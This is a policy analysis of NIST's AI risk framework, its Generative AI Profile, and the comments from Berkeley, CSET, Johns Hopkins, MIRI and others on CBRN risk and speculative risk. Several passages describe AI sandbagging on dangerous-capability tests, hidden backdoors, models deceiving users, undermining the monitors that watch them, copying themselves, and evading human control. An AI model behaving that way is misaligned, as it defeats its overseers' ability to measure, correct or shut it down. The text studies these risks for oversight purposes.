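NIST had principled reasons for not emphasizing general-purpose models. In the initial draft, it wanted the framework to be "technology agnostic and applicable to context-specific use cases", and it kept much the same aim in later versions. Separate rules for each kind of model would soon go out of date, as BERT and GPT-3, the leading examples in the 2022 letters, already have. Even Schuett and Anderljung partly agreed. They wanted lists of the risks specific to language models or image generators, but thought these should go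 in profiles or the companion guide.

Version 1.0 allows for this through "cross-sectoral" profiles, which cover models or activities common to many sectors. NIST gives "the use of large language models" as an example. The word "use" points more to the companies that buy or adapt a model than to the company that trains it.

This division of labour left the developers of base models with little specific guidance when they most needed it. NIST published version 1.0 two months after the launch of ChatGPT, and the Generative AI Profile eighteen months after that. A profile also can't fully fix the framework, because it reuses the framework's numbered outcomes. If Map 5.1 starts from expected use, the writer of a profile has to explain that unexpected use counts too. NIST could have avoided this by adding a few words to the main text, which would have helped hospitals as much as AI laboratories.

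### Berkeley's own profile

The Berkeley group published a profile for general-purpose models in 2023 without waiting for NIST, and the latest version appears to be 1.1, from January 2025. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) keeps NIST's functions and numbering and adds guidance under each outcome. It is mainly for developers of the largest models.

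The profile sets nine minimum steps for its users, several of which restore what NIST had left out or only partly accepted. Under Map 1.1, developers identify reasonably foreseeable "uses, misuses, and abuses", including help with cyberattacks or weapons. Under Map 1.5, they set limits on the risk they will accept, and the profile uses NIST's sentence about stopping work as the example. They also track mis-specified objectives and other important risks, even when they cannot yet measure them.

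The addition under Govern 2.1 may be the most useful. Barrett and colleagues advise each company to take on the tasks for which it has enough information and ability to act constructively, or much more of either than others in the supply chain. In the earlier example, the model's developer would test for scam letters and for errors that could affect all its customers, and the hospital would check the summaries against real patients' notes. The rule is rough, and companies could disagree about who knows more, but it gives them a basis for dividing the work, which NIST's idea of shared responsibility does not.

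Version 1.1 also covers newer worries about the models themselves. These include sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it could on a test for dangerous abilities; situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of its own circumstances; and hidden backdoors that may be impossible to remove reliably. The profile treats manipulation and deception as possible causes of severe harm, which addresses part of what FLI meant by disloyalty.

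Evidence that developers follow the profile is thin. The Berkeley group tested its draft guidance retrospectively on foundation models and published the results separately. Such a test can show whether the guidance is workable, but not whether it would have changed a company's decision to release a model. The researchers argued in *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published by Tech Policy Press, that standards of this kind should be mandatory for developers of foundation models and that regulators should have the power and resources to enforce them.

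Agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence, were on the list of subjects for a future version. The centre instead gave them a separate 67-page profile in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The profile's premise is that model-centred guidance cannot deal adequately with systems that make decisions and pursue goals of their own. CSET's 2022 suggestion that NIST think of AI systems as actors now looks much less speculative than it did then.

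## The Generative AI Profile: weapons risks and the exclusion of speculative ones

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, nine months after NIST published the AI RMF. The order required NIST to write a companion to the framework for generative AI (models that produce text, images, video or other content) within 270 days. NIST published the Generative AI Profile on the last day, 26 July 2024.

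A public working group, which had more than 2,500 members according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, had already begun discussing the subject. NIST gave it four topics: governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (tracking where a text or image came from and who has changed it). NIST explains in the final text, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), that its suggested actions mainly address these topics. A risk outside them was therefore unlikely to get many actions of its own.

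NIST published a draft on 29 April and took comments until 2 June. Eight of the ten safety groups that responded filed on the last day, including FLI and METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. NIST then had less than eight weeks to read the comments and finish the profile. CSET did not comment on the draft, but it and the Berkeley researchers had answered a broader request for information in February.

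### What changed between April and July

NIST cut the profile's suggested actions from more than 400 in the draft to just over 200 in the final text, according to its *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. The final text lists 12 risks, ranging from confabulation (confident false statements, often called hallucination) to environmental damage. CBRN weapons come first only because the list is alphabetical. NIST tags each action with the risks it addresses. About 30 actions are tagged for CBRN and about 70 for "information integrity", which covers disinformation and the reliability of content. The larger number for information integrity reflects the working group's interest in provenance.

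NIST also rewrote the CBRN entry. The draft wording below comes from AgencyIQ's *What life sciences companies need to know about NIST's new AI guidance* and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024), a comment from a university centre that works on pandemics and biological weapons. ("GAI" is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI.)

| Draft, April 2024 | Final text, July 2024 | What changed |
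|---|---|---|
| "CBRN Information" | "CBRN Information or Capabilities" | The category covers more than facts |
| "materially nefarious information" | "materially nefarious information or design capabilities" | Help with designing a weapon now counts |
| "other dangerous biological materials" | "other dangerous materials or agents" | The last item is no longer only about biology |
| GAI "may increasingly facilitate eased access" | "In the future, GAI may enable malicious actors" | The danger moves into the future |
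| Weapons-planning ability "should be carefully monitored" | Assessments "would be enhanced by monitoring" it | Advice becomes an observation |

The entry thus became broader and less urgent. The broadening fits a request from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The centre thought "CBRN Information" was too broad, because it would include general facts about anthrax bacteria, which occur in nature. It also thought the category was too narrow, because a robotic laboratory that made a pathogen by itself would be extremely dangerous without giving anyone information. It proposed "CBRN Capabilities" instead, limited to abilities that could enable harm to a whole society. NIST added "Capabilities" but kept "Information", and its definition mentions only design capabilities. The definition still mostly excludes the robotic laboratory, although NIST suggests monitoring which tools a model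 can access.

The centre also wanted NIST to treat the four kinds of weapon separately, because AI tools for biological design were improving quickly while nuclear and radiological tools were not, and a company would need different precautions for each kind. NIST kept them together.

The centre had more success with its complaint about timing. It listed four CBRN actions from the draft, all about keeping dangerous information out of training data. The final text adds actions for companies to prepare a test plan before they develop a highly capable model, evaluate its capabilities before and after release, and monitor it in use.

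These later stages matter because outsiders can undo some precautions taken during training. The developers of Evo, a biological design tool, left certain viruses out of its training data for safety, but made the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) freely available. Within a month someone had trained Evo further on the protein shells of a group of viruses that infect humans. These viruses are not known to cause disease, but the case shows that leaving data out of training may achieve little once anyone can download and retrain the model.

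### The rule about speculative risks

NIST limits the profile to risks that had "an existing empirical evidence base" when it was written. It excludes, for example, "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems", though it says future updates may consider them.

There are good reasons to exclude speculative risks. NIST's work is measurement, and a company can't test for a danger that nobody knows how to detect. NIST itself describes the science of AI measurement and safety as "generally immature". Without an estimate of a danger's probability, a company also can't decide how much to spend on it compared with leaks of personal data, which already happen. A list of imagined disasters could go on indefinitely, and companies might take the whole profile less seriously if they thought part of it was science fiction.

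But there may be no evidence of a harm until it happens. If an ability first appears in next year's model, nobody can collect evidence about it until a company has trained that model, and by then the company may also have released it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made this argument about models with downloadable weights, which a developer can't recall or reliably repair. It therefore wanted companies to assess future capabilities as well as current ones. The rule also fits badly with NIST's own definition of risk, which combines probability with the size of the consequences, because an uncertain probability isn't necessarily low.

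The rule is difficult to apply to the weapons entry. NIST relied on studies that compared the help people got from language models with what they could find through a search engine. The models added little, and NIST concluded that they did not substantially raise the likelihood of an attack. It also said that making a weapon still takes expertise, materials and equipment. The centre was less reassured by this kind of evidence. In one OpenAI study, experts with access to a model did better on every measure. The differences were not statistically significant, but a small study can easily miss a moderate effect. The centre also noted that none of the small studies had tested a model trained specifically on relevant scientific data, or a language model combined with a biological design tool.

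So the profile includes a risk that NIST itself places "in the future" and that the evidence mostly counted against. A strict reading of the rule would exclude part of the CBRN entry. But researchers in 2024 could test for the risk by giving some people a model and others only the internet. In practice, NIST seems to have required a way to measure the risk rather than evidence that the harm was likely, which is a more sensible rule than the one it wrote down.

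NIST applies a similar standard to whistleblowers. It suggests protecting employees who report that their organisation is breaking the law or poses a "specific and empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety. An engineer with a reasonable worry about an untested capability might not qualify, though such a warning could prompt the company to test for it.

The profile partly addresses dangers that are hard to measure. Under Measure 1.1, companies should already document the risks they cannot measure. The profile adds that they should explain why they cannot measure them and include them when estimating how much risk the system adds. This would help with a known danger that lacks a good test, but not with one that a company left off its list because NIST had called it speculative.

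### Deception, autonomy and loss of control

None of the 12 risks is an AI system acting against its developer's wishes. NIST discusses deception mainly under confabulation, where a model misleads people because it produces plausible text whether or not it is true. NIST also says a model might falsely claim to be human, but it does not discuss a model that misleads people in pursuit of a goal. It includes "autonomous agents" in a list of security threats without explanation.

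The executive order defined "dual-use foundation models" partly by the serious dangers they could pose. It gave three examples: help with CBRN weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control through deception or obfuscation. NIST quotes the start of this definition in the profile's first footnote but stops before the dangers. The profile has categories for the first two dangers but not for the evasion of human control. The order did not require NIST to add one, but NIST is unlikely to have considered the idea too unusual for a government document, since the order had already included it.

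The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, asked NIST to add misalignment as a risk category. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) defines misalignment as a mismatch between an AI system's objectives or behaviour and what people value, intend or expect. An everyday example it gives is sycophancy, in which a model tells users what it expects they want to hear. MIRI argued that more capable systems might deceive their users, weaken the security systems that monitor them or copy themselves elsewhere. It conceded that current models lacked many of the abilities needed to do this.

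NIST did not add the category, and it removed the draft's brief mention of the subject. According to MIRI, the draft listed "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" under "Human-AI Configuration", the category for problems such as relying too much on a chatbot. MIRI wanted to move the phrase to its own category, but the final definition of Human-AI Configuration omits it.

MIRI had much more success with its suggested actions. NIST's action on reviewing safety guardrails when a system operates in "novel circumstances" is almost identical to MIRI's, including the advice to re-examine the reasons for thinking the system safe. NIST also used MIRI's sentence about warning systems that detect when people use a model in a new domain. It left out MIRI's example of a system that has gained new information or capabilities.

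One edit reversed the meaning of a MIRI recommendation. MIRI wanted companies to test an AI system "for its ability to circumvent security and safety measures", but the final profile has them test the system's "vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures". MIRI was worried that the system itself might circumvent its safeguards, whereas NIST's version is most naturally read as being about users doing so. MIRI also recommended protocols to ensure that companies could switch systems off "even in the face of strong incentives to the contrary", and NIST's action ends at "when necessary". The omitted words were the point of the recommendation, since a company may be most reluctant to switch off the system that earns it the most money.

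The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favoured licensing advanced AI, also urged NIST to cover "takeover risk", in which AI systems permanently escape human control, and the particular risks of agents. Anticipating the objection that a text generator is not an agent, it argued in *What's Missing from NIST's New Guidance on Generative AI* that a model that can write an essay can also write a strategic plan, and that agents might be as common as chatbots within a few years. NIST added neither subject to the list. Takeover was speculative by any standard in 2024, but the omission of agents is harder to justify, because companies were already building them and NIST could have covered their ordinary failures without mentioning takeover.

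NIST suggests that companies plan how to stop developing or deploying a system that poses "unacceptable negative risk". A neighbouring action repeats most of the framework's conditions for stopping work, but replaces "catastrophic risks are present" with "large-scale risks could occur". The new wording is less alarming and probably covers more cases. Staff are also more likely to find it, because it is in a numbered action instead of an introductory chapter.

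### The requests from Berkeley and CSET

The two February letters were more about procedure than new categories of risk. In *Response to NIST Request for Information*, Barrett, Newman and Nonnecke (2024) recommended that developers who plan to publish a model's weights first offer the model in a form they can still control. They should publish the weights only once they are confident that they can manage the risks, because they can't shut down systems that other people build with published weights. NIST mentions staged release as an example of an approach companies might consider for risks within their tolerance, but does not tell them to wait for any particular level of confidence. Barrett and colleagues also wanted general capabilities tested early in development, which NIST's action on "risk-relevant capabilities" partly covers.

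CSET (2024) concentrated on red-teaming. It distinguished tests that a developer runs itself, tests that a developer designs but outside experts carry out, and tests that an independent organisation fully controls. CSET said developers of frontier models should use all three. NIST recommends both internal and external evaluations, but it classifies red teams by whether their members are experts, ordinary users or a mixture. It also says red teams often work "in collaboration with system developers". A company could follow this advice without giving an outside organisation full control of a test.

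CSET advised including subject-matter experts in CBRN tests, since a model's answer might be dangerous only when used by someone who already knows a lot. Some of the relevant nuclear knowledge is classified, so the experts may have to come from the government. NIST suggests involving "national security professionals" where a system may raise national security risks. CSET also wanted the seriousness of an incident to depend partly on how many people it exposed to harm. NIST's minimum contents for an incident report include the impacts and the "Stakeholder(s) Impacted", but do not explicitly include the number of stakeholders.

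| Request | From | Final profile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover CBRN capabilities as well as information | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Adds design capabilities | Taken up in part |
| Separate the four kinds of weapon | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Keeps one category | Left out |
| Address CBRN risks after training too | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Adds testing and monitoring | Taken up |
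| Release in stages before publishing weights | Barrett and colleagues | Gives staged release as an example | Taken up in part |
| Use three kinds of red team for frontier models | CSET | Recommends internal and external evaluation | Taken up in part |
| Include experts in CBRN tests | CSET | Involves national security professionals | Taken up |
| Add a misalignment category | MIRI | Has no such category | Left out |
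| Argue that a dangerous system is safe before continuing | MIRI | Suggests minimum thresholds for release | Left out |
| Cover takeover and the risks of agents | Center for AI Policy | Mentions agents without discussing them | Left out |

The profile also addresses some older requests. NIST describes "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model and so become prone to the same failures. GovAI and FLI had both raised this danger in 2022. Under Map 1.1, NIST suggests documenting plans for "foreseeable misuse, abuse, and off-label use", which is close to what UC Berkeley had requested for the framework itself.

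### Separate guidance on misuse

On the day it published the profile, NIST also released a draft from its new US AI Safety Institute, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), known as NIST AI 800-1. The profile is for anyone who builds or uses generative AI, while the draft is for developers of foundation models and covers only deliberate misuse. Its seven objectives include, in order, anticipating misuse, protecting the model from theft, measuring the risk, deciding on release and reporting publicly on what the developer has done. Its examples of misuse include biological weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images of children.

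The two documents came from different parts of the executive order. METR's *Response to Bureau of Industry and Security Proposed Reporting Requirements* (2024) links the misuse guidance to the order's section on testing dual-use models. METR wanted the bureau, another part of the Commerce Department, to refer to the voluntary guidance in its planned rules on what developers must report.

This division of labour explains why the profile has so little detail on weapons, but not why it has a gap on loss of control. Guidance on misuse does not cover a model that evades its developer's safeguards without a malicious user, and NIST excludes the more advanced cases from the profile as speculative.

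The institute published a second draft in January 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 that month, but the profile did not lapse with the order because NIST had already published it as voluntary guidance. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### Whether the 2024 assessment still holds

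Within a year, developers had stopped relying on NIST's conclusion about weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make CBRN weapons. In July OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

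Neither company had shown that its model would make an attack succeed, and NIST's point about expertise and equipment is still partly valid. But while NIST took the lack of a clear effect as mild reassurance in 2024, two leading developers added safeguards a year later because they couldn't rule one out. Models have become far more capable since then, so companies should now treat the profile's CBRN assessment as a summary of old studies. NIST foresaw the need for updates but does not seem to have revised the entry.

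The government remained interested in weapons risks after the change of administration. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, including CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The plan also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. That instruction names only the AI RMF, but applying it to the profile as well would change the profile much more than the framework. Three of the profile's 12 risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) deal largely with these subjects, and information integrity alone accounts for about a third of the tagged actions. NIST was still revising the framework in August 2026.

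Meanwhile, the government has been developing another approach to frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which federal officials could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about this framework. Outside groups therefore can't tell whether it covers loss of control, what level of weapons capability would cause concern, or who decides.
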